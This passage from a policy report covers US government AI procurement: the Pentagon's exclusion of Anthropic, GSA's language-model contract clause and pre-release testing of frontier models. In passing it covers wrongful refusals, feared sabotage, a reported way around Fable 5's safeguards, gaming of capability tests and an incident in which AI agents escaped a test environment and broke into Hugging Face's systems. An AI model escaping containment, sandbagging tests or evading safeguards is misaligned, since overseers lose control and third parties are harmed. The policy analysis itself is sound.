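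Testing reduces this uncertainty but cannot remove it. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of producing no wrongful refusals, yet a system that makes 50,000 requests a day would encounter about five. Deliberate tampering, such as the hidden functions that officials might fear in DeepSeek's models, could be even harder to find.

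Anthropic's best reply is that these problems affect every developer's models. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, and the Pentagon decides when to install one. A version that passes stays unchanged until the Pentagon replaces it. The two disputed restrictions were also only contract terms, so they could not make Claude stop working during an operation.

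The government's conduct also casts doubt on its fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. After designating Anthropic, the Pentagon planned to keep using the company's models for up to six months, and Michael was still trying to reach an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

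On the evidence, the Pentagon has good reason to choose another supplier for systems in which a refusal could lead to deaths, but much less reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its models. An elected government also has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces fight, and a company that disagrees can decline to sell. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and his offer to help replace Claude would have allowed both sides to end the relationship.

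The government replied that ending its own agreement would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary debarment also restricts subcontracting. But the debarment rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and a standard AI model might qualify as one. The Pentagon could have dealt with this gap by banning Claude only in systems that had to perform the two disputed tasks, but nothing in the record shows that it considered doing so.

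In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, addressed contract termination. Termination is milder than a supply-chain designation because the developer loses only the work under that contract. It can still supply other contractors, and it does not carry an official label that may frighten private customers.

### What Anthropic lost

Agencies began complying with Trump's order the same day. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its AI service for federal staff, and the Treasury and State departments cut off access soon after. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Lin's March injunction reversed much of this, and GSA restored the company's products on April 3, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

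Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled them after the designation, but the government argued in the California case that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended. It is therefore unclear how much of the $200 million Anthropic received or lost.

Private customers also reacted quickly, and more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in warfare. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and were rebuilding products for the government. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely,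 according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them entirely would go further than the law requires, since contractors may still use Claude in unrelated commercial work.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking an injunction, and assumed that every measure would take effect. The section 4713 exclusion that remains in force is much narrower.

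Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of that, while a loss of $3 billion would have been about a fifth. As with Kaspersky, the main threat to the company was how other customers would react to the government's actions. Anthropic kept growing during the dispute, and its revenue rate had passed $30 billion by April. Lin thought this growth showed little about the harm the orders could do, because her injunction had blocked most of them since March.

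### Pressure on a developer's safety limits

The Pentagon used the prospect of military sales, and then the threat of exclusion, to press Anthropic, a frontier developer, to weaken its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic could have met the demand by changing one contract.

The pressure does not appear to have made Anthropic drop the two disputed restrictions. There is no public evidence that it has dropped them, and the company told Reuters after the September ruling that it remained confident in its position. Anthropic had given up most of its other limits in ordinary negotiations, before Hegseth threatened to designate it.

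Rivals have benefited from Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February 27 orders. According to OpenAI, the agreement permits use for all lawful purposes but limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud and keep control over their safety filters. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater".

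OpenAI's arrangement formally gives the Pentagon more freedom, but a developer that controls the filters on a cloud service can interfere with its model more easily than Anthropic could with a copy already running on Pentagon systems. If the Pentagon were mainly concerned about a supplier's technical ability to interrupt military work, OpenAI's arrangement would be at least as worrying. The Pentagon was willing to accept it, which suggests that it cared more about the right to decide how models are used than about the technical risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

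The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could discourage other safeguards. The majority treated Claude's built-in limits as part of the risk, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. An official must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority deferred considerably to the Pentagon when it accepted those findings about Anthropic. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has reason to remove refusals from its government models, including some that prevent dangerous mistakes. It also has reason to say less about its models' weaknesses, since Anthropic's warnings about what Claude could not safely do helped start the dispute.

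## The GSA contract clause for language models

GSA has written standard terms for every company that sells language models through its government-wide contracts, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over one company's terms. GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026, after two drafts and months of objections from suppliers. Most of it concerns who may see and use the government's data. A few terms relate to safety, and one term in the drafts could have made models less safe.

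### The policies behind the clause

The clause implements three White House documents. In one of them, the April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to maximize their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States" and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry and admit uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model may not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion, and its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements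 unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. An agency that ends a contract because the vendor broke these principles can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

A second budget-office memorandum, M-26-04, turned the principles into purchasing requirements in December 2025. Agencies must obtain the developer's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. The Energy Department's own version of the terms binds subcontractors at every tier.

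Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* pointed out that the two principles can conflict. Suppose an official asks a model why death rates in childbirth differ between racial groups. An accurate summary of the research might discuss discrimination in hospitals, and another official might call that answer ideological. Even if a developer tests that an answer matches the evidence, it cannot test in advance whether a future official will consider the answer dogma.

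### From the March draft to the final text

GSA first circulated a version of the clause in January 2026, published a draft for comment in March and issued a heavily revised draft in June, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). GSA released the final text around the end of September as a class deviation, so it could use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

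| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI | Only AI developed and produced in the United States, with no foreign components | Vendors "maximize" use of models from US companies that foreign governments cannot compel; incidental foreign components allowed | Requirements on origin and foreign control remain, with exceptions for some open models |
| Ideological content | No slant towards "ideological dogmas"; no intentional partisan judgements | Ban spelled out to cover training data, fine-tuning and system prompts | Ban removed; "reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
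| Flowdowns | Contractor answers for any company that provides the AI | Four sets of terms, depending on a company's role | Only subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open models | Foreign ones banned with all other foreign AI | Foreign open-source components allowed if incidental and safe | No foreign-control flowdown for fully open models or open-source components; no such exception for open-weight models |
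| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after a breach | Contractor pays all reasonable costs | Cap, with the percentage left blank | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

Suppliers obtained most of these changes. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its risk-based approach to foreign ownership (PSC, 2026). It still wanted a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions in that draft, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA refused, but it made further changes after receiving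 more than 75 comments over the summer.

Two changes were unfavorable to suppliers. The government can now suspend a model without citing a performance problem. The June draft exempted language models in common products such as word processors, but the final text covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. An office assistant like Microsoft's Copilot would normally fit that description. However, the clause no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally.

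The cap on removal costs may leave the government with very little, because the contractor pays no more than a quarter of the order's value. If removing a model from a $400,000 order costs the agency $150,000, the agency recovers at most $100,000. Anthropic has offered Claude to agencies for $1, and the cap on an order at that price would be 25 cents. For such a contract, losing the customer is a much stronger penalty than paying the removal costs.

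GSA has explained little of its reasoning. When it published the March draft, it said it would consider comments but not formally respond to them, and it does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the final text. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had used the comments to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify what contractors must do and make the clause more commercially workable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but thought some terms could still keep companies out of the government market (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

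### American AI and open models

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The ban applied equally to all foreign countries, so it would have excluded a model from the French company Mistral even on an isolated server in Virginia. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* noted that the ban would also have excluded American products with a foreign open-source component. Software firms build on open-source code from many countries, so it would have hurt many of the American companies it was supposed to favour, and they helped to defeat it.

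The June draft came closer to a security rule. It required contractors to maximize their use of models that a US-incorporated company develops and runs, and where no foreign government can compel disclosure of government data. Companies controlled by an "adversary" government, such as China's or Russia's, could not develop the core model. The rule against foreign compulsion addresses the danger that led to the Kaspersky ban. Incorporation in the United States is a weaker test, because an agency cannot learn from it how well a company protects its models or limits misuse.

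The final text retains requirements on origin and foreign control but relaxes them for some open models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the new definitions:

- **Fully open model.** The architecture, parameters, code and training data are all public for inspection, along with the data used for validation and testing.
- **Open-weight model.** The parameters are public, but the corresponding training code and data are not.
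- **Open-LLM component.** This is open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute.

Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components. This exception covers few of the best-known open models, because most, including DeepSeek's R1, are only open-weight. A vendor that runs a retrained copy of R1 in Ohio under its own brand name would have trouble satisfying the clause, even though no data goes to China. The clause thus covers more Chinese models than Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek does.

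A reason to treat the two kinds of open model differently is that someone who can read the training data and code has a better chance of finding material that teaches a model to insert flaws on a certain date. But the data may run to trillions of words, and publishing it doesn't prove that the developer used it. To check, an inspector would have to repeat the training at great expense, and might still get a slightly different model. Britain's inspectors had a similar problem when they could not match Huawei's source code to the software in British networks.

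In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia, a chipmaker that also releases open models, wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC called the June flowdowns unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that downloads weights from a website usually has no negotiated contract with the developer to which the new terms could be added.

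GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data, and the clause must flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model used with that data. This solves the problem for a developer that only publishes weights, but it also narrows the clause's influence on frontier developers. If an agency buys a tool for summarizing permit applications, and a cloud company runs the model on its own isolated servers, the model's developer never handles the agency's data, so the clause does not have to flow down to it. The June draft would have required the clause to flow down to that company because it developed the model.

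### Notice of weaker guardrails and violations

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The same deadline applies to changes that increase bias or make the model less truthful or less capable. This notice requirement is the term closest to what someone worried about frontier models would want. The agency may not see a change to a filter, and a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests can look like an improvement to most users.

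To comply, a developer that handles government data has to compare each update with the version it replaces, decide which differences are material and track which agencies use that version. For example, a developer might loosen a filter on hacking questions because customers complain of false alarms. If its government service uses the same filter, it has a week to tell the agencies. It doesn't have to tell a hospital that uses the commercial version, and it may keep the looser filter for both. The tests could still benefit commercial customers, because a developer that finds an unintended weakness in a shared model would probably fix it for everyone.

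Contractors give notice after the change, so officials may use the weaker model for a week before they hear of it. The drafts also began the notice period only when the contractor identified the problem, so a developer that tests thoroughly would have more to report than one that tests carelessly. An agency could reduce the incentive to test carelessly by requiring a fixed set of guardrail tests for each update.

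Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. For example, a developer that is the contractor would have to report that it had accidentally trained a model on an agency's prompts. If the developer is a subcontractor, it needs to tell the contractor in time to meet the deadline. The developer therefore needs a way to detect such mistakes and a person responsible for reporting them. This duty does not require the developer to tell its other customers.

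The March draft gave vendors 72 hours to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and required them to send daily updates afterward and preserve logs for at least 90 days. These duties concerned incidents affecting information or systems. A theft of model weights from the agency's service would probably have qualified, but a theft of the same weights from a separate research cluster might not have counted as an incident under the agency's contract.

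The June draft added a requirement that contractors give notice 30 days before any planned change that was made to comply with foreign laws and affected their services. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks and protect them against theft. A developer that strengthened a safeguard to comply with EU law might therefore have had to report the change to the US government. The requirement could have delayed the improvement or prompted questions about foreign influence, but would not have blocked it.

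### The government's right to test

The final clause lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft required vendors to provide tools that let agencies test the system in use themselves. Testing that system matters because its filters or instructions may differ from those in the developer's commercial product, so results from the commercial product might not apply.

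Both drafts let the government keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass, and such training would seriously weaken any published test of jailbreak resistance. But secrecy also makes a failure hard to challenge. If an agency reports that a model is biased and doesn't show the questions, the developer can't tell whether the model or the test is at fault.

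The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects to combining it with "unsolicited ideological content". Its legal director, Corynne McSherry, said the phrase could mean different things to different people and might allow officials to reject a vendor because they dislike its model's output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought the final text left some room for political misuse, though less than the drafts. GSA removed most of the "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still provide documents about them on request, including testing methods.

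The right to test places few direct demands on a developer's commercial models. The clause doesn't set a pass mark for safety or require the government to run any test before buying. But if an agency found that a shared model helped users plan a cyberattack, the developer would have good reason to fix it for all customers. GSA can use CAISI's expertise through a testing agreement separate from the clause.

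### Limits on using government data

Both drafts prohibited vendors from using government prompts and answers to train or improve models. Vendors also had to keep the data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. The training ban changes little for a developer that already promises business customers not to train on their data. The rule that staff should not read government data is stricter. The June draft called for systems that process the data without human review and keep activity logs that do not show the data's content.

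The final text allows companies that provide hosting, security, maintenance and similar services access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It also defines "government usage context" as records that show how the government works or allow someone to infer its non-public activities. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one country's ports might reveal a coming sanctions decision, even if nobody could read the questions. Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman had proposed a similar test at GSA's July hearing.

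These limits protect agencies, but they can hinder a developer's monitoring for misuse. Commercial services commonly use software to flag suspicious conversations and staff to review some of them. Suppose a criminal steals an official's login and uses the agency's chatbot to write malicious software. An automated filter might stop him, but if it only raised an alert, the developer's staff might not be allowed to read enough of the conversation to understand the alert, and the agency would have to investigate. A developer can meet these rules by sending alerts to the agency and building a government version with tighter access. Neither step requires it to change how it handles commercial data.

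### Precedence over the developer's terms

When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements. Commercial purchases usually start from the vendor's terms instead. A developer whose usage policy conflicts with the clause must either accept the government's terms or decline the contract. Its other customers remain bound by the ordinary policy.

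The March draft went much further. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", similar to the "any lawful use" term the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, and prohibited AI from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* placed the draft in the context of the government's break with Anthropic. The dispute may have influenced the wording, but GSA had circulated its first version in January, before the Pentagon excluded the company.

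The draft's ban on refusals did not require a developer to retrain a model or alter its weights. That distinction could produce the wrong result, because refusals trained into the model could stay, even clumsy ones, while a separate filter that blocks instructions for making a biological weapon might count as a discretionary policy. Filters are often easier to adjust than trained refusals, so a developer that moved its safeguards into the weights to keep them would make them harder to correct.

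EFF objected that terms of this kind can weaken safety. The law firm Ward & Berry made the technical case in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, arguing that developers build safety mechanisms into models during training and cannot easily disable them without changing how the model works. The firm also argued that softening these mechanisms would create hazards for both the government and contractors.

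The government has a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows that a safeguard suited to the public can obstruct a health agency. But that agency needs an exception for its own scientists, not a rule that exposes every filter in every agency's chatbot. The March draft let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the relevant paragraph for a particular order, so they could have tailored the limits. It would have been safer to make the safeguards the default and let agencies and vendors negotiate exceptions.

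In June GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract or order. The licence would no longer let an agency that bought a chatbot for benefit claims use it for surveillance. But the draft kept the ban on refusals, and Will listed no change to it in the final text. If the ban remains, a developer that sells to civilian agencies has reason to prepare a government version with fewer filters. It could leave the filters on its commercial service unchanged, so the clause would weaken the safeguards on government models without making other customers' models safer.

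### Safety practices the clause does not mention

The clause does not require testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The March draft called for vendors to provide existing documents such as system cards, in which many frontier developers describe such tests, but a developer that had not run any would have had no results to provide. The provision on notice of weaker guardrails also applies only where guardrails already exist, and the clause sets no minimum strength for them.

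The clause also does not require a developer to protect its model weights during training or while its own researchers use them, and neither does FedRAMP. The drafts mentioned weights only to protect vendors. The March draft said vendors did not have to alter them, and the June draft said vendors did not have to disclose them.

The clause also does not require a developer to report serious misuse by its other customers. If criminals used the commercial version of a model to attack a hospital, the developer would not have to tell GSA unless the attack also involved a violation, a relevant change or an incident under its government contract. The agency might be using the same model, with the same weakness. GSA could close this gap by requiring notice of serious misuse of any version of a model it buys, and by applying the duty to the model's developer even when another company handles the government's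 data.

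## Pre-release testing of frontier models as a condition of sale

GSA's clause lets the government test a model that an agency has bought, but it does not require testing before release. The government tests unreleased models in a separate process, which developers join voluntarily. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to make that process more formal for models that are unusually good at hacking. His order does not make participation a condition of federal contracts, but agencies could add that condition themselves. A developer that wants their business might then have little choice but to participate.

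### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, also tests American models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024. On May 5, 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release for cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI has reported completing more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026).

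This work already has a link to purchasing. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's AI service for federal staff.

Testing has continued since the June order, but the public has learned less about it. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

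### What the order provides

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in software. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on June 2, responds to models of this kind with a process in four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
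2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

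The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it.

The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have created one without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. Industry had worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Trump called off the signing of that draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks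 and other technology leaders. He signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

Covered status could also help a developer sell its model. The order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help other agencies, states, hospitals, banks and utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Two releases under government pressure

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version for general use with stronger safeguards. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, and to comply, Anthropic had to disable both for all customers. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says Amazon had reportedly shown officials a way around the safeguards. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's filters against hacking requests and agreed to work with officials on security procedures.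 Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 returned only for some American organizations.

OpenAI had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6 in late June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly warned the company not to release it without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

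CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the release as having a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." But the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that the government was now licensing frontier models in practice.

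### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline but told companies on August 4 that they would not publish the framework. Its tests and thresholds are classified, and although The Next Web reports that the framework itself is not, only participating companies may see the details. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

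Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's staff apparently face limits on using it.

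The limit on staff access could affect safety practices more than the tests do. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks before selling it, and a thief or a careless employee can do damage in that time. But a limit that applies only during the 30-day review ends just as the developer prepares to give the model to many more people, and does not protect earlier copies.

Results from testing a version close to launch are more likely to apply to the product customers will use, but the developer has little time to act on them. It can adjust a filter in days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability may take much longer. Testing an early version as well would give the developer more options.

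Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Testing before release matters most for these models because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Some companies that work with open weights fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists participants including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). There is no public list of designated models. OpenAI has rated its GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, but that is the company's own category and does not show how the NSA classified the model.

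### How purchasing could make testing compulsory

Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman argues that the order's disclaimer can make little difference even if it is sincere, because the government can compel developers through what it buys. She describes three ways it can do this.

Congress could require agencies to buy only from developers that take part in pre-release testing, much as Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act made them buy technology that disabled people can use. This would be the most visible and legally secure method.

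The president could instead act through the budget office and the procurement rules. FedRAMP began as guidance, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Energy Department has already made compliance with the "unbiased AI" principles material to winning contracts and receiving payment. Under NSPM-11, defence and intelligence agencies must end contracts with firms whose conduct conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies.

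An agency could also act alone, contract by contract. It might give extra points to bidders whose models have been through the testing process, or consider participation when judging whether a bidder can perform the work. Main contractors could require their suppliers to participate, partly to avoid making false claims to the government about AI they did not build. Tillipman expects participation to be an advantage in bid evaluation first and a minimum requirement later.

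Agencies have a reason to require participation in pre-release testing even without being told to. Few of them can test a frontier model's hacking ability, and no official wants to have chosen the model that causes a major breach. A developer's participation helps officials defend their choice. It may be weak evidence of safety, though, because the NSA's designation means that a model is unusually dangerous, not that its safeguards work.

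### Has it happened?

The record since June supports only part of Tillipman's argument. GSA did not make pre-release testing a general condition of sale in its October clause, which was the best opportunity to do so. FedRAMP's criteria for prioritizing AI products do not concern model testing either. Tillipman also cited CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, as a framework that had become a requirement. Three weeks later the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments, so agencies can also relax requirements when suppliers object to the cost.

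Pressure through individual contracts would be harder to see, because the terms could be scattered across thousands of solicitations or never written down. TechTarget warned that taking part in testing might become an unofficial requirement for firms with government contracts. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, three months before the order, had shown developers that they could lose government business in a dispute.

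However, the events of June and July are poor evidence that government purchasing can influence developers. Commerce used export controls to cut Anthropic off from every customer, whereas an agency that refuses to buy withholds only its own business. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing this happen. Both companies had also been letting CAISI test their models since 2024, before either threat, so some of their cooperation needed no pressure.

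The size of federal contracts also limits what a purchasing condition can achieve. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in April 2026, and expects a new model to raise that by 10%. A review that delayed the launch by a month would cost it $250 million in sales, more than the full value of the Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic. A developer that valued the contract only for its revenue would give it up rather than accept the delay. It would probably accept a review that ran during its normal launch preparations, since that would cost it very little.

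### Objections to a secret standard

Tillipman accepts that the test questions should be secret. Publishing them would let developers train models to pass, as with GSA's tests, and criminals could learn from the attacks they contain. The NSA also draws on intelligence about foreign hackers that it cannot share.

She also objects to hiding the standard and the reasons for a decision. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A small developer that loses a contract because its rival's model has been through the government's process could challenge how the agency scored the bids, but perhaps not the classified test behind the score. It might not know how to qualify next time.

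Large developers have an advantage, even if nobody intended it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that firms without a briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the process, which would leave their models untested.

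Hiding the exact threshold is easier to justify than hiding the whole framework. If developers knew that a model became covered when it completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, a developer could avoid the designation by training its model to stop at 59 in tests. The government could keep that number secret and still publish who may apply, what kinds of ability it tests, how long a review takes and how a company can contest the result.

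In a structure like the one Tillipman proposes, CAISI would publish the methods, accredited outside assessors would run many of the tests, and the NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. The outside assessors are the weakest part of the plan if developers choose and pay them, as Microsoft did for its government cloud. An assessor that the government chose and paid would have less reason to be lenient.

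### Proposals for a mandatory review

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that lobbied for the Pentagon's AI security framework, proposed requiring safety reviews of frontier developers that seek government contracts. The rule would make testing a minimum condition of sale to the government. It would probably not need the licensing power that the June order disclaims, since a developer could refuse the review and still sell to other customers.

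OpenAI published a broader plan in early June that also ties procurement to safety evaluations. Its main proposal is a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan's purchasing condition depends on tests and assessors that do not yet exist. For example, there is no agreed way to measure whether people might lose control of a model, and the plan does not define the "severe risk" that developers must evaluate. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

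Testers do not yet have methods for measuring some risks, which is a serious objection to any review that agencies would have to enforce soon. An official cannot fairly reject a bidder for failing a test that no one has designed. This is a reason to begin with risks that testers can already measure to some extent, such as hacking ability and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and to add others as methods improve.

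Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for new ones. Khan says OpenAI's requirements could be a tollbooth for a start-up about to join the frontier, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays. The government could remove much of that burden by doing the tests itself. Khan suggests this might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors for about five companies. If six developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, the testers would review about two models at a time (24 × 30 / 365).

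Political misuse of the review is a more serious danger, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Officials could delay a critic's review and hurry a favoured rival's. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and a right to appeal would make this harder, but the current framework offers none of them publicly. Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews so that outsiders can question them.

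### What testing has changed in released models

The clearest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. In 2025, CAISI found security flaws in the product, and a trial attack that exploited them worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's summary of the company's account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and met with the company roughly weekly. Both arrangements were voluntary and did not depend on a sale to the government.

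Fable 5 changed more visibly, since Anthropic made its filters stricter before the model returned. But the export controls forced that change after the model was on sale. CAISI's tests and the government's request came before the wider release of GPT-5.6, but the public does not know whether OpenAI altered the model or its safeguards as a result.

OpenAI made much larger changes before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It delayed parts of the model's development, encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them and added monitoring that can stop the model's unauthorized actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks in tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government buyer would want to influence safety practices like these.

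OpenAI attributes these safeguards to its own safety policy and to an accident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It had also said that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and fear of another forced withdrawal may have encouraged caution. But its published explanation does not attribute any particular safeguard to a government test or contract.

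After a developer fixes the flaws CAISI reported, CAISI could show what its work achieves by publishing how many flaws there were, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. The British board that oversaw Huawei's inspection centre published comparable information for years without revealing how to exploit the flaws. GSA could ask for the same figures from any developer whose models it offers to agencies.

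## What the cases have in common and where they differ

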